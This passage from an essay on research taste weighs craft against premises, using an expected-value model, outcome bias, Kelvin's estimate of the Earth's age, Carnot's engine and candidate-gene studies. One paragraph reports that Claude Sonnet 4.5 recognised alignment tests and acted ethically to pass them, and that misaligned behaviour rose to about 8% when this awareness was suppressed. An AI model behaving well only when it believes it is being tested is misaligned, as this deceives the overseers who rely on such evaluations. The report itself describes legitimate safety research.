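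The probabilities and values in such a calculation still depend on someone's beliefs about the world. Duerr and Fischer accept that evidence for an idea often bears on whether to pursue it, and that early success is a legitimate reason to continue. So an assessor can endorse a project without believing its hypothesis, but still needs beliefs about what is likely and what would be worth knowing.

### Nanda's account of taste

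Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest description of taste as something people learn. People notice problem selection most, but his broad definition also includes exploration, where a researcher has to tell a real anomaly from noise and know when to abandon a line of inquiry. It also covers designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses, and distillation, which means finding the central claim in messy results and working out where readers will get confused.

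He says that when he has a beautiful hypothesis that he wants to believe but does not quite trust, he feels a kind of instability. He tries to find its source and design an experiment that targets it. If the design is bad, he can think of many other explanations for any result it might give.

Distillation and experiment design depend least on a worldview. Someone who thinks interpretability will never make AI safer can still see that an experiment changed two variables at once, or that a paper's main result is hard to find. In exploration, the same reader can say whether a strange result is probably an artefact. It is harder to say whether the result deserves another month of work, because that depends on the purpose of the research. In problem selection, the reader can judge whether a project is feasible, but cannot call it important without taking a position on the agenda.

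Nanda traces taste to four sources, and premises enter into all of them. The first is intuition, which comes from seeing how many decisions turned out. He recommends speeding this up by predicting a mentor's advice before asking for it and then studying what was surprising, but a student who does that will absorb the mentor's premises along with the skill. The second is a conceptual framework. In his field it includes the linear representation hypothesis, an empirical premise that models represent concepts as directions in their internal activity. A researcher who holds it will design different experiments from one who doesn't. The third is a strategic picture of what matters in the field, which is a worldview and in Nanda's case includes the aim of making very capable AI safe. The last is conviction, which keeps people going through setbacks. He warns that researchers usually acquire it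 long before their intuitions are good.

He defines taste broadly because he thinks good judgment is a fairly general skill, and getting better at one kind of decision often helps with others. If he is right, an assessor can learn something about how a researcher chooses an agenda by watching how they choose experiments. But his evidence is his own experience, and he also says that taste often transfers poorly from other fields and can bring bad habits with it. It is still unclear how well skill at small decisions predicts skill at large ones, which is an important question for the craft view.

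People also learn the two kinds of decision at very different speeds. Researchers get feedback within minutes or days on tactical judgments, such as how to read a plot or set up an experiment, but may wait months or years for feedback on strategic ones, such as which problem to choose. Suppose a researcher gets a clear answer on two tactical decisions a week and two strategic ones a year. After five years, they will have about 500 tactical answers and 10 strategic ones. Someone who guesses right half the time has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten, so a strategic record that good is weak evidence of taste. The same success rate over 500 decisions could not plausibly be luck. An assessor can therefore find out whether someone has tactical taste, but may never learn whether they have strategic taste.

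The philosopher Jamie Shaw, whose argument Fischer reports, doubts that strategic taste exists in some kinds of research. Shaw argues that when work has no practical deadline, we can treat all proposals as equally likely to lead to success. Choosing between them is then "a matter of taste", like preferring tea to coffee. Fischer disagrees that basic research has no deadlines of its own, because a field that waits too long may lose the people able to do the work, but agrees that the success of basic research is harder to predict.

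### The argument in steps

The case for the craft view goes like this:

1. An agenda leaves most research decisions open, so people who share all its premises can still make different choices.
2. Given those premises, some choices are better than others, and which ones are better depends on what follows from the premises, not on whether they are true.
3. A competent judge can work out what follows from premises that the judge does not believe.
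4. The judge can therefore tell good choices from bad ones without deciding whether the agenda is right.
5. Taste is mainly the ability to make these choices well.

Logicians similarly separate an argument's reasoning from its premises. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All fish have gills, whales are fish, so whales have gills" is valid, although whales are not fish and have no gills. An argument is *sound* only if it is valid and its premises are true. This is a stricter standard than calling an experiment sound because its evidence supports its claims. On the craft view, taste is like validity because a judge can check the reasoning and leave the premises for someone else to assess.

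The comparison also explains why true premises are not enough. "All dogs are mammals, poodles are mammals, so poodles are dogs" has true premises and a true conclusion, but the reasoning is invalid. Similarly, a researcher can inherit the right agenda, reason poorly and still get a good result by luck.

But an argument's validity is easier to judge than the quality of a research choice. A logician can check the form of an argument about whales without knowing anything about whales. Judging whether one experiment would reveal more than another requires beliefs about instruments, statistics and how such experiments tend to go wrong. So step 2 is not quite right, because better choices follow from the agenda's premises together with a lot of background knowledge.

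This suggests that an assessor should grant only the premises that set the agenda apart, and hold the researcher to the background knowledge they both accept. For example, a sceptic about interpretability and an enthusiast usually agree about what makes a fair comparison between two methods. When the two sides also dispute the background knowledge, as when they don't trust each other's instruments, the assessor has less to judge by. Step 5 has the same weakness as the last step of the argument for the premise view, since a person who defines taste as choosing the right problem will reject it.

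### The careful crank

An astrologer might believe that the position of the planets at birth determines which illnesses people get. She might collect birth times from hospital records, correct them for historical changes to the clock, calculate every chart twice and write up her methods clearly. This would be excellent work if her premise were true, but most people would still hesitate to say she has good research taste. As a real example, Lakatos noted that the seventeenth-century literature on witchcraft is full of careful observations, sworn testimony and even experiments.

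A defender of the craft view can argue that good craft should have led the astrologer to abandon astrology. A good experimenter would compare the real charts with charts based on shuffled birth times, and find that the shuffled ones predict illness just as well. If she responded by adding an asteroid to the charts, and another after the next failure, her programme would be degenerating by Lakatos's standard, and her critics could say so without taking a position on whether the planets affect illness.

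That reply works only if the assessor grants the premise as something to pursue, not as a fact. If it were certain that planets cause illness, comparing real charts with shuffled ones would be a waste of time, and an astrologer would be right to skip it. But if the assessor lets her work on the premise only as an open question, her failure to test it counts against her.

The answer does not work for cranks whose premises nobody can test yet. If the astrologer's claim were about illnesses that would appear in fifty years, she could keep producing careful work without being corrected by the results, and an assessor who looked only at craft would have to rate her highly. To rate her lower, the assessor would have to ask why she believes the claim, which means assessing her choice of premises. Alignment researchers who work on systems that do not exist yet are partly in the same position, although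 their premises may be much better supported than hers.

### Skilled work on a false premise

People who hold the premise view also object that skilled work on a false premise is wasted, and sometimes it is. Lakatos quotes the chemist Frederick Soddy on the nineteenth-century chemists who measured atomic weights with great precision without knowing that their samples were mixtures of different kinds of atom. Soddy thought their results were about as interesting as the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

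Often, though, some of the work outlasts the premises behind it. Bohr's identification of the helium lines held up after physicists abandoned his orbits. Skills can survive too. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team announced that it was giving up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would work instead on whatever seemed most useful for making advanced AI go well. The team argued that the skills, tools and tastes people had developed under the old goal carried over to other important problems.

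One of the team's examples came from Anthropic's alignment tests on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Interpretability researchers partly suppressed this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. Researchers in the field had long hoped for a complete account of how a model works, but this work needed only the field's methods and judgment.

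This answers the objection for some work but not all. A team reporting on its own change of direction has a motive to think its earlier work was useful, and the parts that survived might have come sooner if people had aimed at them from the start. So a funder may admire a researcher's judgment and still be right not to pay for ten years of work on a premise the funder thinks is false.

### Choosing premises as a skill

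Defenders of the craft view can also reply that choosing and testing premises is itself a skill. Nanda's team provides an example of how this can go wrong. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into components that people can interpret. It took up the work because the technique might provide an interpretable description of any activity inside a model. Looking back, the team said that in the first six months after the paper that started its interest, it had learned little about whether the technique could do this.

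The problem was the choice of measurements. Researchers kept improving how closely the components reproduced the original activity for a given degree of simplicity. A perfect match would have been a great result, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error meant. The team learned more once they tested the technique on tasks where it should help if the premise were right. For instance, the team predicted that a classifier built from interpretable components would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They now ask whether success on any such task would make them believe they had made progress towards their goal.

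An outsider could have asked that question in early 2024 without knowing whether sparse autoencoders would work, and an enthusiast and a sceptic could have agreed on the answer. So at least part of the skill of handling premises can be assessed conditionally. It may be the part that matters most, since a researcher who tests premises early wastes less time on false ones. Nanda has changed his mind in this way. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, said in its introduction to an interview with him that he still thought interpretability very useful, but perhaps for different reasons than before.

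Still, defenders of the craft view who reply this way concede a lot to the premise view. An assessor who counts the choice of premises as part of taste has to examine the researcher's reasons for holding them, and will use their own knowledge of the world to do it. The defenders can no longer claim to stay neutral about everything, but they can still claim that an assessor can respect how someone reached a conclusion while thinking it false. This is nearly the position of those defenders of the premise view who ask for well-supported premises instead of true ones, and the two sides mostly differ over how much weight the choice of premises should get. The reply does not help much with value premises, because no experiment tests them.

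It also helps least with the large, slow decisions, where there are few results to learn from. One commenter on the DeepMind team's announcement wrote that they had left interpretability off a list of research problems in AI safety years earlier because this outcome was entirely foreseeable. Another objected to the new plan because the most important breakthroughs almost never come with a theory of how they will be useful, and said that Newton and Darwin could not have supplied one. The first commenter may have had better judgment than the researchers who spent those years on interpretability, but this was a single judgment about one field and could have been right by luck.

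## How premises and craft combine in the value of a project

If the two views differ mainly over how much weight to give the choice of premises, it helps to see how premises and craft affect a project's value. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers, and separates disagreements about a researcher from disagreements about the world.

### Two researchers and two judges

Suppose a project would be worth *c* if its premises held. Let *p* be the probability that they hold, and *r* the share of the value that survives if they fail. The project's expected value is

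*V* = *c*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*].

Here *c* stands for craft, because it is what a conditional assessment is meant to measure. In the worst case *r* is 0, so a false premise makes the work worthless and *V* is *c* times *p*.

Researcher A is very skilled but works from premises that are probably false. Researcher B is much less skilled but has a more believable agenda. Two judges agree about the skill of both researchers and disagree about the world:

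| | Craft | First judge's *p* | Expected value | Second judge's *p* | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Researcher B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The first judge thinks B's project is worth twice as much as A's, while the second thinks A's is worth twelve times as much as B's. Both judges use the same conditional scores for the projects, 0.9 and 0.3. The scores are informative, but a funder can't tell from them alone which project to back.

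Because A's craft is three times B's, A's project has the higher expected value unless B's premises are more than three times as likely to hold. A funder who doubts the gap is that large can back A without settling anything else. If A and B work on the same agenda, they share the same *p*, which cancels out, so craft alone ranks them correctly whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.01. Conditional assessment therefore works well for choosing between two candidates for one team, but it can't rank people across agendas by expected value.

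The table also assumes that both agendas would matter equally if their premises held. If A's agenda would matter ten times as much, the first judge should value A's project at 0.9 and prefer it to B's, despite thinking A is probably wrong. People who try to prevent unlikely catastrophes often reason this way. Sometimes nobody can say how much more one agenda would matter than another. Fischer, who also values experiments by their expected gain, thinks there may be no meaningful comparison between experiments in widely different fields, even when they compete for the same money.

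Fischer's probabilities also combine premises with craft. The chance of getting a result depends on whether the phenomenon exists and on whether the experiment is sensitive enough to detect it. A search can find nothing because the particle doesn't exist or because the detector is poor, and someone who sees only the null result can't tell whether the premise or the craft was at fault.

In the model, doubling *p* helps exactly as much as doubling *c*, but in some real searches a small improvement in a premise helps far more than a large improvement in execution. Drug developers screen compounds in laboratory tests and animals on the premise that the results predict what will happen in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, simulated this process to explain why the cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, after inflation, even though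 the tools improved enormously. When good candidates were rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's results and patients' outcomes could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the test's brute-force efficiency.

Each stage of screening multiplies the ratio of good candidates to bad ones. If a test passes half the good compounds and one in twenty of the bad ones, the ratio improves tenfold. If the test's results are unrelated to whether a compound works in patients, it passes both at the same rate, and the ratio stays the same however many compounds the laboratory screens. Such a test may still predict the next laboratory test very well, so the people running it will think they are succeeding. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the industry's problems come from a decline in good disease models. Their simulation can't confirm this, but it shows how little speed may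 help when the premise behind a test is poor.

### Which one explains the differences between researchers

In the same model, either premises or craft can be the main component of taste, depending on whom one compares. When *r* is 0, the logarithm of a project's value is the sum of the logarithms of *c* and *p*. If craft and premises vary independently, the variances of these two logarithms add up to the total variance, so one can calculate the share each contributes.

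Suppose craft has a standard deviation of 0.3 on this scale, so a researcher one standard deviation above the middle is about 35% better. Across a whole field, premises might have a standard deviation of 1.0, which is a factor of about 2.7. Premises then account for 1.0²/(1.0² + 0.3²), or about 92%, of the variance. Within one agenda, premises might have a standard deviation of only 0.1. If craft varies as much as before, premises then account for 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.3²), or 10%, of the variance, and craft accounts for the other 90%.

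Geneticists have had this trouble with the question of whether genes or environment matter more. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) called the analysis of variance a "local analysis" because its result depends on the population sampled. He also denied that anyone can divide a single outcome among its causes when those causes interact. If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Craft and premises multiply each other in the model, so nobody can say how much of A's 0.09 is due to craft.

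Lewontin mainly argued against the belief that if a factor explains a large share of the variance, it is the place to intervene. Even when a trait is entirely heritable in a population, a simple change of environment can alter it completely. The same error is easy to make about research. If everyone on a team holds the same false premise, premises explain none of the differences between team members, yet correcting that premise might do more good than any amount of training. Premises might also explain 92% of the differences across a field where nobody knows how to teach people to choose better ones.

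The shares also become ambiguous if craft and premises are correlated. Suppose skilled researchers tend to find better premises, with a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of craft and premises. In the whole-field example, about 22% of the variance then belongs to the two jointly. That part could be credited to craft, because skill led people to the premises, or to the premises, because they made the work valuable.

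In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) applied a similar decomposition to real careers, with luck in place of premises. They modelled the impact of each work as a stable factor belonging to the person multiplied by a random factor drawn afresh for every work. Their data included about 1.2 million scientists, and they measured a paper's impact by its citations over ten years. Luck contributed more than half of the variance on a log scale in all 28 fields they studied, in science and the arts. Its share was 52% in theoretical computer science and nearly 56% in space science and astronomy. They noted that luck's share approaches 100% when the people in a field have similar ability, so it too depends on the comparison group.

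The stable factor does not measure craft alone. People who hold premises that are popular in their field may collect more citations for the same work. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) reported a correlation of only 0.19 between the factor and winning a Nobel Prize, and concluded that the factor might reflect skill at marketing. The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nobel Prizes are so rare that even a good measure of quality would correlate with them only modestly. But *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), which extends this research to programmers, also warns against treating the factor as ability, partly because social influence made success diverge from quality in experiments with cultural markets. We therefore can't tell from citation records how much of the difference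 between researchers comes from their premises.

### Work that outlasts its premises

So far, a project with a false premise has been worth nothing. Now let *r* be the value it has in that case. If *p* is 0.2 and *r* is 0, the project's expected value is 0.2*c*. Raising *r* to 0.25 adds 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. If *c* is 1, that doubles the expected value. The gain is large because the premise will probably fail. At a *p* of 0.9, the same change adds less than 3%.

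A higher *r* also makes disagreements about premises less important. Suppose both projects in the table would keep half their value if their premises were false. The first judge now values A's project at about 0.50 and B's at 0.24, and the second values them at 0.63 and about 0.17. Both now prefer A, although neither has changed their beliefs about the premises. The first judge switches to A once *r* is a little more than 13%. Conditional assessment is therefore safer across agendas in fields where people produce measurements and tools that others can use whatever they believe.

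One way to raise *r* is to test the premise early and move on if it fails. Suppose a researcher spends the first tenth of a project on a decisive test. If the premise holds, they spend the remaining nine-tenths on the original plan. If it fails, they spend that time on another agenda with the same one-in-five chance of being right. When value is proportional to time, the expected value is 0.2 × 0.9*c* + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2*c*, or about 0.32*c*, compared with 0.2*c* for someone who never checks. Few real tests are decisive, but even an imperfect one can be worth a tenth of the project's time when the premise is doubtful.

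Another way is to design an experiment that teaches something whatever the result. Fischer's example is Isaac Newton's work on sunlight. Newton split a beam with a prism, let one part of the spectrum through a hole to a second prism, and watched where it landed. If all the rays in sunlight were alike, the position would not depend on which part he let through. It did, but the opposite result would also have settled whether the rays were alike. Physicists' similar case for the Large Hadron Collider rested on a core principle of quantum mechanics, which would have failed at those energies if the collider had found neither the Higgs boson nor anything else new. The collider was guaranteed to find something only if that principle held, so physicists had replaced a doubtful premise with a much safer one.

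Raising *r* can reduce craft. Fischer notes that an instrument sensitive to many things is more likely to turn up surprises, but that breadth can conflict with precision. The muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab was designed only to measure one property of one particle, and it did so more precisely than anyone had before. In the model, raising *r* from 0 to 0.25 is worth losing almost half of *c* if *p* is 0.2, but only about 3% of *c* if *p* is 0.9. An assessor therefore can't tell which design shows better judgment without some idea of how likely the premise is.

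Conditional assessment can miss part of a project's value. An assessor who grants the premises as facts sets *p* to 1, which reduces the formula to *V* = *c*. Because *r* drops out, the assessor gives no credit for an early test or a useful fallback. To avoid this, the assessor can ask what the project would be worth if the premises held and what it would be worth if they failed. Both answers are conditional, so the assessor can give them without taking a position on the agenda, and a funder can combine them using their own estimate of *p*.

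A written proposal may not contain enough information for the second answer. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that two ideas with the same text can be in very different positions if someone has already tested the assumptions behind one of them.

Researchers can also forget the "if". Ellis and Spiegler (2024), in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, modelled a researcher who needs an assumption to interpret data. She goes ahead whenever the assumption seems plausible enough, then updates her beliefs as though it were certainly valid. Her long-run beliefs can depend on accidents of her history and reach what Ellis and Spiegler call "false certitude". A researcher who reasons this way has little motive to raise *r*, because she no longer considers that she might be wrong.

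### When there is no conditional score to give

The model assumes that an assessor can find *c* while setting *p* aside, but for some agendas *c* does not exist. Suppose a management researcher's premise is that firms succeed because of their "vitality", which she describes as whatever makes a firm succeed. Every possible result fits this premise, so granting it gives an assessor no reason to prefer one choice of firms or measurements to another. Her agenda therefore has no *c*, and it would be a mistake to give it a low one because the premise is false.

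Contradictory premises cause a related problem, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an assessor who granted all of them could justify any choice. Assessors can sometimes avoid this by working from a consistent part of the agenda, as Bohr's colleagues did when they checked his predictions. If no part is clear enough to use, the assessor should withhold the score and say why. The assessor can fairly criticise the researcher's craft for failing to make the premises usable, and a sympathetic colleague could make the same criticism.

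In other cases the premises are clear but the judge can't reason from them. A judge who has never taken an agenda seriously may not know which of its questions are still open, or which result would surprise its supporters. The judge may also bring standards that the agenda rejects. Fischer's example is Galileo's telescope observations, which were not worth making by the standards of Aristotelian physics but were well worth it by those of the physics they helped establish. An Aristotelian asked to score them conditionally would have had to adopt a different idea of what counts as progress, as well as different beliefs about the heavens.

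Disbelief can also lower the conditional score directly. Suppose the first judge finds A's premises so implausible that the whole project looks careless, and gives A a *c* of 0.45 instead of 0.9. If a funder then multiplies by the judge's *p* of 0.1, the project scores 0.045 instead of 0.09, because the judge's doubt has been counted twice. It would take experiments to find out how often judges make this mistake. When they do, asking for the two scores separately on a form doesn't help, because the judge's doubt about the premises is already included in *c*.

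### Judging a choice by what the researcher knew

All the values above are expectations formed before anyone knows whether the premises hold. Afterwards, the project is worth *c* if the premise held and *rc* if it failed. Decision analysts insist that the outcome does not change how good the original choice was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote one of them, Ward Edwards, who called a decision a bet and said that judging it must depend on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". If A's premises turn out to be true, A's project will have been worth ten times what the first judge expected, but that alone does not show that the judge was wrong to put the odds at one in ten.

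People find this rule hard to follow. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a man of 55 with chest pain had a heart operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The students knew the odds and saw the same decision with a good outcome and a bad one. Across all the cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the outcome was good. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Those who saw the good outcome rated the decision between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations higher. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64, though that estimate is imprecise.

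Participants in these experiments had all the relevant odds, which assessors of research rarely have. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be legitimate evidence about what the decision maker privately knew. Suppose a researcher's evidence gave a premise either a 60% or a 20% chance of being true, and an assessor considers these two cases equally likely. The chance that the researcher had the stronger evidence rises from 50% to 75% if the premise turns out to be true, and falls to 33% if it turns out to be false. The outcome is therefore useful evidence, but the assessor would learn much more from the researcher's actual reasons.

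Premises still matter when we judge choices by what people knew. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) warns against judging decisions by their results, which poker players call "resulting". But its first requirement for a good decision is "factual competence", meaning that the decision maker has gathered and understood the relevant information and has an accurate picture of how the world works. This is close to requiring well-supported premises. So the right *p* for assessing taste is the one the evidence supported at the time, which may differ from both the researcher's confidence and the assessor's.

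Reconstructing that *p* years later is difficult, because everyone knows what happened and the field's standards may have changed. Fischer reports Szymon Miłkoś's proposal that scientists document their private assessments of what is worth pursuing, so that colleagues can examine them. If researchers also wrote down how likely they thought their premises were, an assessor could later check whether about a fifth of the premises they put at 20% held. This check would take dozens of premises per researcher, and few people test that many broad ones in a career.

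## Historical cases of good work on false premises and poor work on true ones

For some old research, we now know whether the premises were true, and we can also read what critics wrote before anyone knew. These cases show whether people at the time could judge the quality of the work separately from the truth of its premises.

### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

In April 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, presented a paper estimating the Earth's age, *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, to the Royal Society of Edinburgh. Rock gets hotter with depth, by roughly 1°F for every 50 feet, so Thomson reasoned that the planet must be losing heat. If it had begun as molten rock, he could use the rise in temperature with depth to estimate how long ago it became solid.

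His calculation treats the Earth as a solid that starts at one temperature throughout and then has its surface kept cold. The cooling spreads inwards. As the cooled layer thickens, the temperature rises more gently through it, so a gentle rise means an old Earth. If *V* is the starting temperature above that of the surface and *κ* measures how fast heat spreads through rock, the temperature gradient at the surface after a time *t* is

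*G* = *V*/√(π*κt*), which gives *t* = *V*²/(π*κG*²).

Kelvin took the Earth's starting temperature to be the melting point of rock, which he put at 7,000°F. From underground measurements near Edinburgh, he calculated a thermal diffusivity, *κ*, of about 400 square feet a year. With a temperature gradient, *G*, of 1/50°F per foot, these values give an age of about 98 million years. A starting temperature of 10,000°F raises the age to 200 million years, and halving the gradient quadruples the result. Because measured gradients varied a good deal from place to place and little was known about how hot rock conducts heat, Kelvin set wide limits of 20 million and 400 million years.

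The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Even with today's best values for its inputs, Kelvin's method gives only 24 to 96 million years, according to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007).

Kelvin's error was in his premises, one of which he stated. He considered whether slow chemical reactions deep underground might be producing heat, and called this extremely improbable but not impossible. He preferred to assume that the Earth was "merely a warm chemically inert body cooling". He also assumed that heat crosses the interior only by conduction, as it does through a solid block.

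### Three critics who accepted the arithmetic

The biologist Thomas Huxley, then president of the Geological Society of London, answered Kelvin in *Geological Reform* (1869). He said he did not doubt the calculations and that his own argument needed them to be correct. He compared mathematics to a finely made mill that can grind anything, though "what you get out depends upon what you put in".

Huxley said this about Kelvin's argument that the rate at which tides slow the Earth's rotation limits its age, although people often quote it as a reply to the cooling argument. He pointed out that nobody knew how much of the apparent slowing came from tides and how much from meteor dust or changes in polar ice. Later in the address, he turned to the cooling argument and asked whether the Earth was nothing but a cooling mass. He suggested that metals too hot to combine with oxygen at great depth might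 do so nearer the surface and give off fresh heat.

Huxley admitted that he was speaking as the geologists' advocate, and he offered no rival estimate. He also argued that 100 million years might be plenty, since 100,000 feet of rock could build up in that time at 1/83 of an inch a year. Kelvin replied the same year in *Of Geological Dynamics*. Huxley had said most geologists thought the Earth's cooling had made no practical difference during the period their rocks recorded, and Kelvin asked what calculation that opinion rested on. The question was fair, because Huxley had shown that the premise was open to doubt, but not that a different premise would change the answer much.

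In 1895, John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, wrote to *Nature* about Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, having first tried to persuade him in private. Perry said it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", and proposed examining the assumptions instead. If heat moves more easily through the deep interior than through the outer rock, the interior can keep supplying heat to the surface, and the temperature gradient there stays steep for much longer.

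If only the Earth's outer 50 kilometres were solid and the fluid below stayed well mixed, Kelvin's starting temperature of about 3,900°C would give an initial temperature gradient of 78°C per kilometre through the solid layer. The gradient would fall only as the whole interior cooled, taking about two billion years to reach the 36°C per kilometre that Kelvin used. American Scientist reports that Perry's own calculation allowed any age up to two or three billion years.

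Kelvin replied that measurements gave no reason to think hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock, as Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* records. This addressed one way Perry's idea could be true, but not the possibility that the interior flows. Kelvin had evidence against a liquid interior, because the Earth responds to tides as if it were as rigid as steel. Perry answered that a material can be rigid over a day and still flow over a billion years. He mentioned cobbler's wax, knowing that Kelvin liked to demonstrate how bullets sink through a layer of it over a year.

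The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin challenged a different premise, that the Earth's surface was once a white-hot liquid. Kelvin, who had by then narrowed his estimate of the Earth's age to between 20 and 40 million years, called this a "very sure assumption". In *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth* (1899), Chamberlin praised Kelvin's computations as masterly and said geology owed Kelvin a great deal. But he thought nothing was more dangerously seductive than "an elaborate and elegant mathematical process built upon unfortified premises".

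Chamberlin argued that if the Earth had formed from meteorites, its early temperature depended on how often they struck. If impacts were infrequent, the heat from each would escape before the next, and the planet could have stayed solid. Metal sinking towards the centre would then release heat over a long period. A colleague, F. R. Moulton, calculated for a simplified case that this could warm the whole Earth by more than 3,000°C. Chamberlin also doubted Kelvin's separate estimate of the sun's age, because atoms might contain enormous undiscovered stores of energy.

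Chamberlin was right about the sun, which runs on nuclear fusion, but scientists now think the early Earth was largely molten. Huxley's chemical heat was not the answer either. All three critics could accept Kelvin's calculation and reject a premise, but only Perry found the premise that mattered most. England, Molnar and Richter argue in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (2007) that Kelvin's main error was to assume that heat moved through the Earth only by conduction, and Stevenson agrees in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists* (2010). The usual explanation is that Kelvin did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. But in 100 million years conduction can draw heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so, so radioactive heat produced below that depth would hardly have affected his result.

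Much of Kelvin's work survived. Geologists came to accept that the Earth has a finite age and that they should estimate it numerically. The same cooling formula now describes how the ocean floor cools and sinks as it moves away from the ridges where it forms. In this case *r*, the earlier model's term for the share of value that survives a false premise, was well above zero.

Kelvin's craft is easier to admire in his 1862 paper than in his work of the 1890s. The early paper sets wide limits on the Earth's age and discusses an alternative source of heat. Later he narrowed the limits, even though Perry had given him a reason to widen them. A colleague who thought Kelvin's premise was probably true could still have criticised him for narrowing them.

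### Carnot's engine

In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*. He wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get from heat, and whether another substance would do better than steam. He relied on the theory that heat is a fluid, called caloric, that cannot be created or destroyed. On this view, an engine gets work from caloric falling from a hot boiler to a cold condenser, much as a mill gets work from falling water, and all the caloric that leaves the boiler reaches the condenser.

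Suppose an ideal engine takes 100 units of heat from the boiler and does 30 units of work, and can run in reverse, using 30 units of work to put the 100 units of heat back. A better engine that got 40 units of work from the same heat could drive the ideal engine in reverse with 10 units of work left over. By Carnot's accounting, all the caloric would be back where it started, so the pair could produce work forever from nothing. Carnot considered this impossible and concluded that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one, whatever substance it uses, and that the limit depends only on the two temperatures.

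But heat is not conserved. When the ideal engine does 30 units of work, only 70 units of heat reach the condenser. The better engine would deliver only 60, so the pair would turn 10 units of heat from the condenser into 10 units of work. This creates no energy, so Carnot's contradiction disappears.

Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and Kelvin in 1851 kept the conclusion but changed the premise. Kelvin's new premise was, roughly, that no engine can get work just by cooling the coldest thing around it. This is one form of the second law of thermodynamics, and it rules out what the better engine would do. Physicists now write the limit as 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*c and *T*h are the temperatures of the condenser and the boiler measured from absolute zero. An engine running between 300 and 450 degrees above absolute zero can turn at most a third of its heat into work.

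Carnot's result survived because his argument compares two engines, and the comparison works with any true principle that rules out the more efficient one. He went wrong where he relied more directly on the conservation of heat. For example, he concluded that the heat needed to warm a gas by one degree at a fixed volume depends on that volume, which is false for an ideal gas.

Carnot suspected that his premise was weak. He wrote in his book that the theory of heat needed careful examination, and his private notes, published decades after his death, show that he came to think of heat as motion. Others found it hard to see how much depended on caloric. In 1849 Kelvin still feared that giving up Carnot's assumption would create countless new difficulties.

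### Laudan's list of successful false theories

Caloric is on a list by Larry Laudan, the philosopher who distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. His paper *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) names a dozen theories that he considered successful in their day and that scientists now reject, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids, and the ether that was supposed to carry light. Laudan was attacking scientific realism, particularly the argument that theories could not be so successful unless they were at least roughly true.

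The philosopher Stathis Psillos replied that realists should credit only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. He argued that the caloric theory's successes did not depend on heat being a material substance, so the failure of that idea gives no reason to distrust the parts that produced them. Carnot's limit fits this reply fairly well, since physicists kept it after abandoning caloric. But Carnot's original proof assumed that heat is conserved, and someone had to replace that premise before anyone could see that the conclusion held without it.

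The philosopher Kyle Stanford objected that realists identify the parts of a past theory responsible for its success by looking at which parts later scientists kept. Anyone assessing research today lacks that hindsight. They should still ask which premises a result needs, because an agenda with one false premise may produce results that don't depend on it. It took about 25 years to find out which premises Carnot's results needed.

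### Candidate genes for depression

Starting in the 1990s, researchers looked for genetic causes of depression by choosing a gene that seemed biologically relevant and comparing people who carried different versions of it. The most popular of these *candidate genes* was SLC6A4, which affects how nerve cells take up serotonin, a chemical that many antidepressants act on. Attempts to replicate its link to depression gave conflicting results. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that a variant of the gene made people more likely to become depressed after stressful events, which could explain the conflict. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018.

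The premise behind this work was that a few common variants in well-chosen genes had effects large enough to find in samples of hundreds of people. Richard Border and colleagues (2019) tested it with data from 621,214 people, in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 depending on the analysis. They registered their analysis plan in advance and took the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times for depression. They could identify a most-studied variant for 16 of these genes.

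One of the 16 variants passed a lenient test for a direct effect on depression, and that effect was tiny. None of the variants changed how strongly trauma or poverty affected depression. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes. One gene, DRD2, was linked to depression in one large dataset but not in the other.

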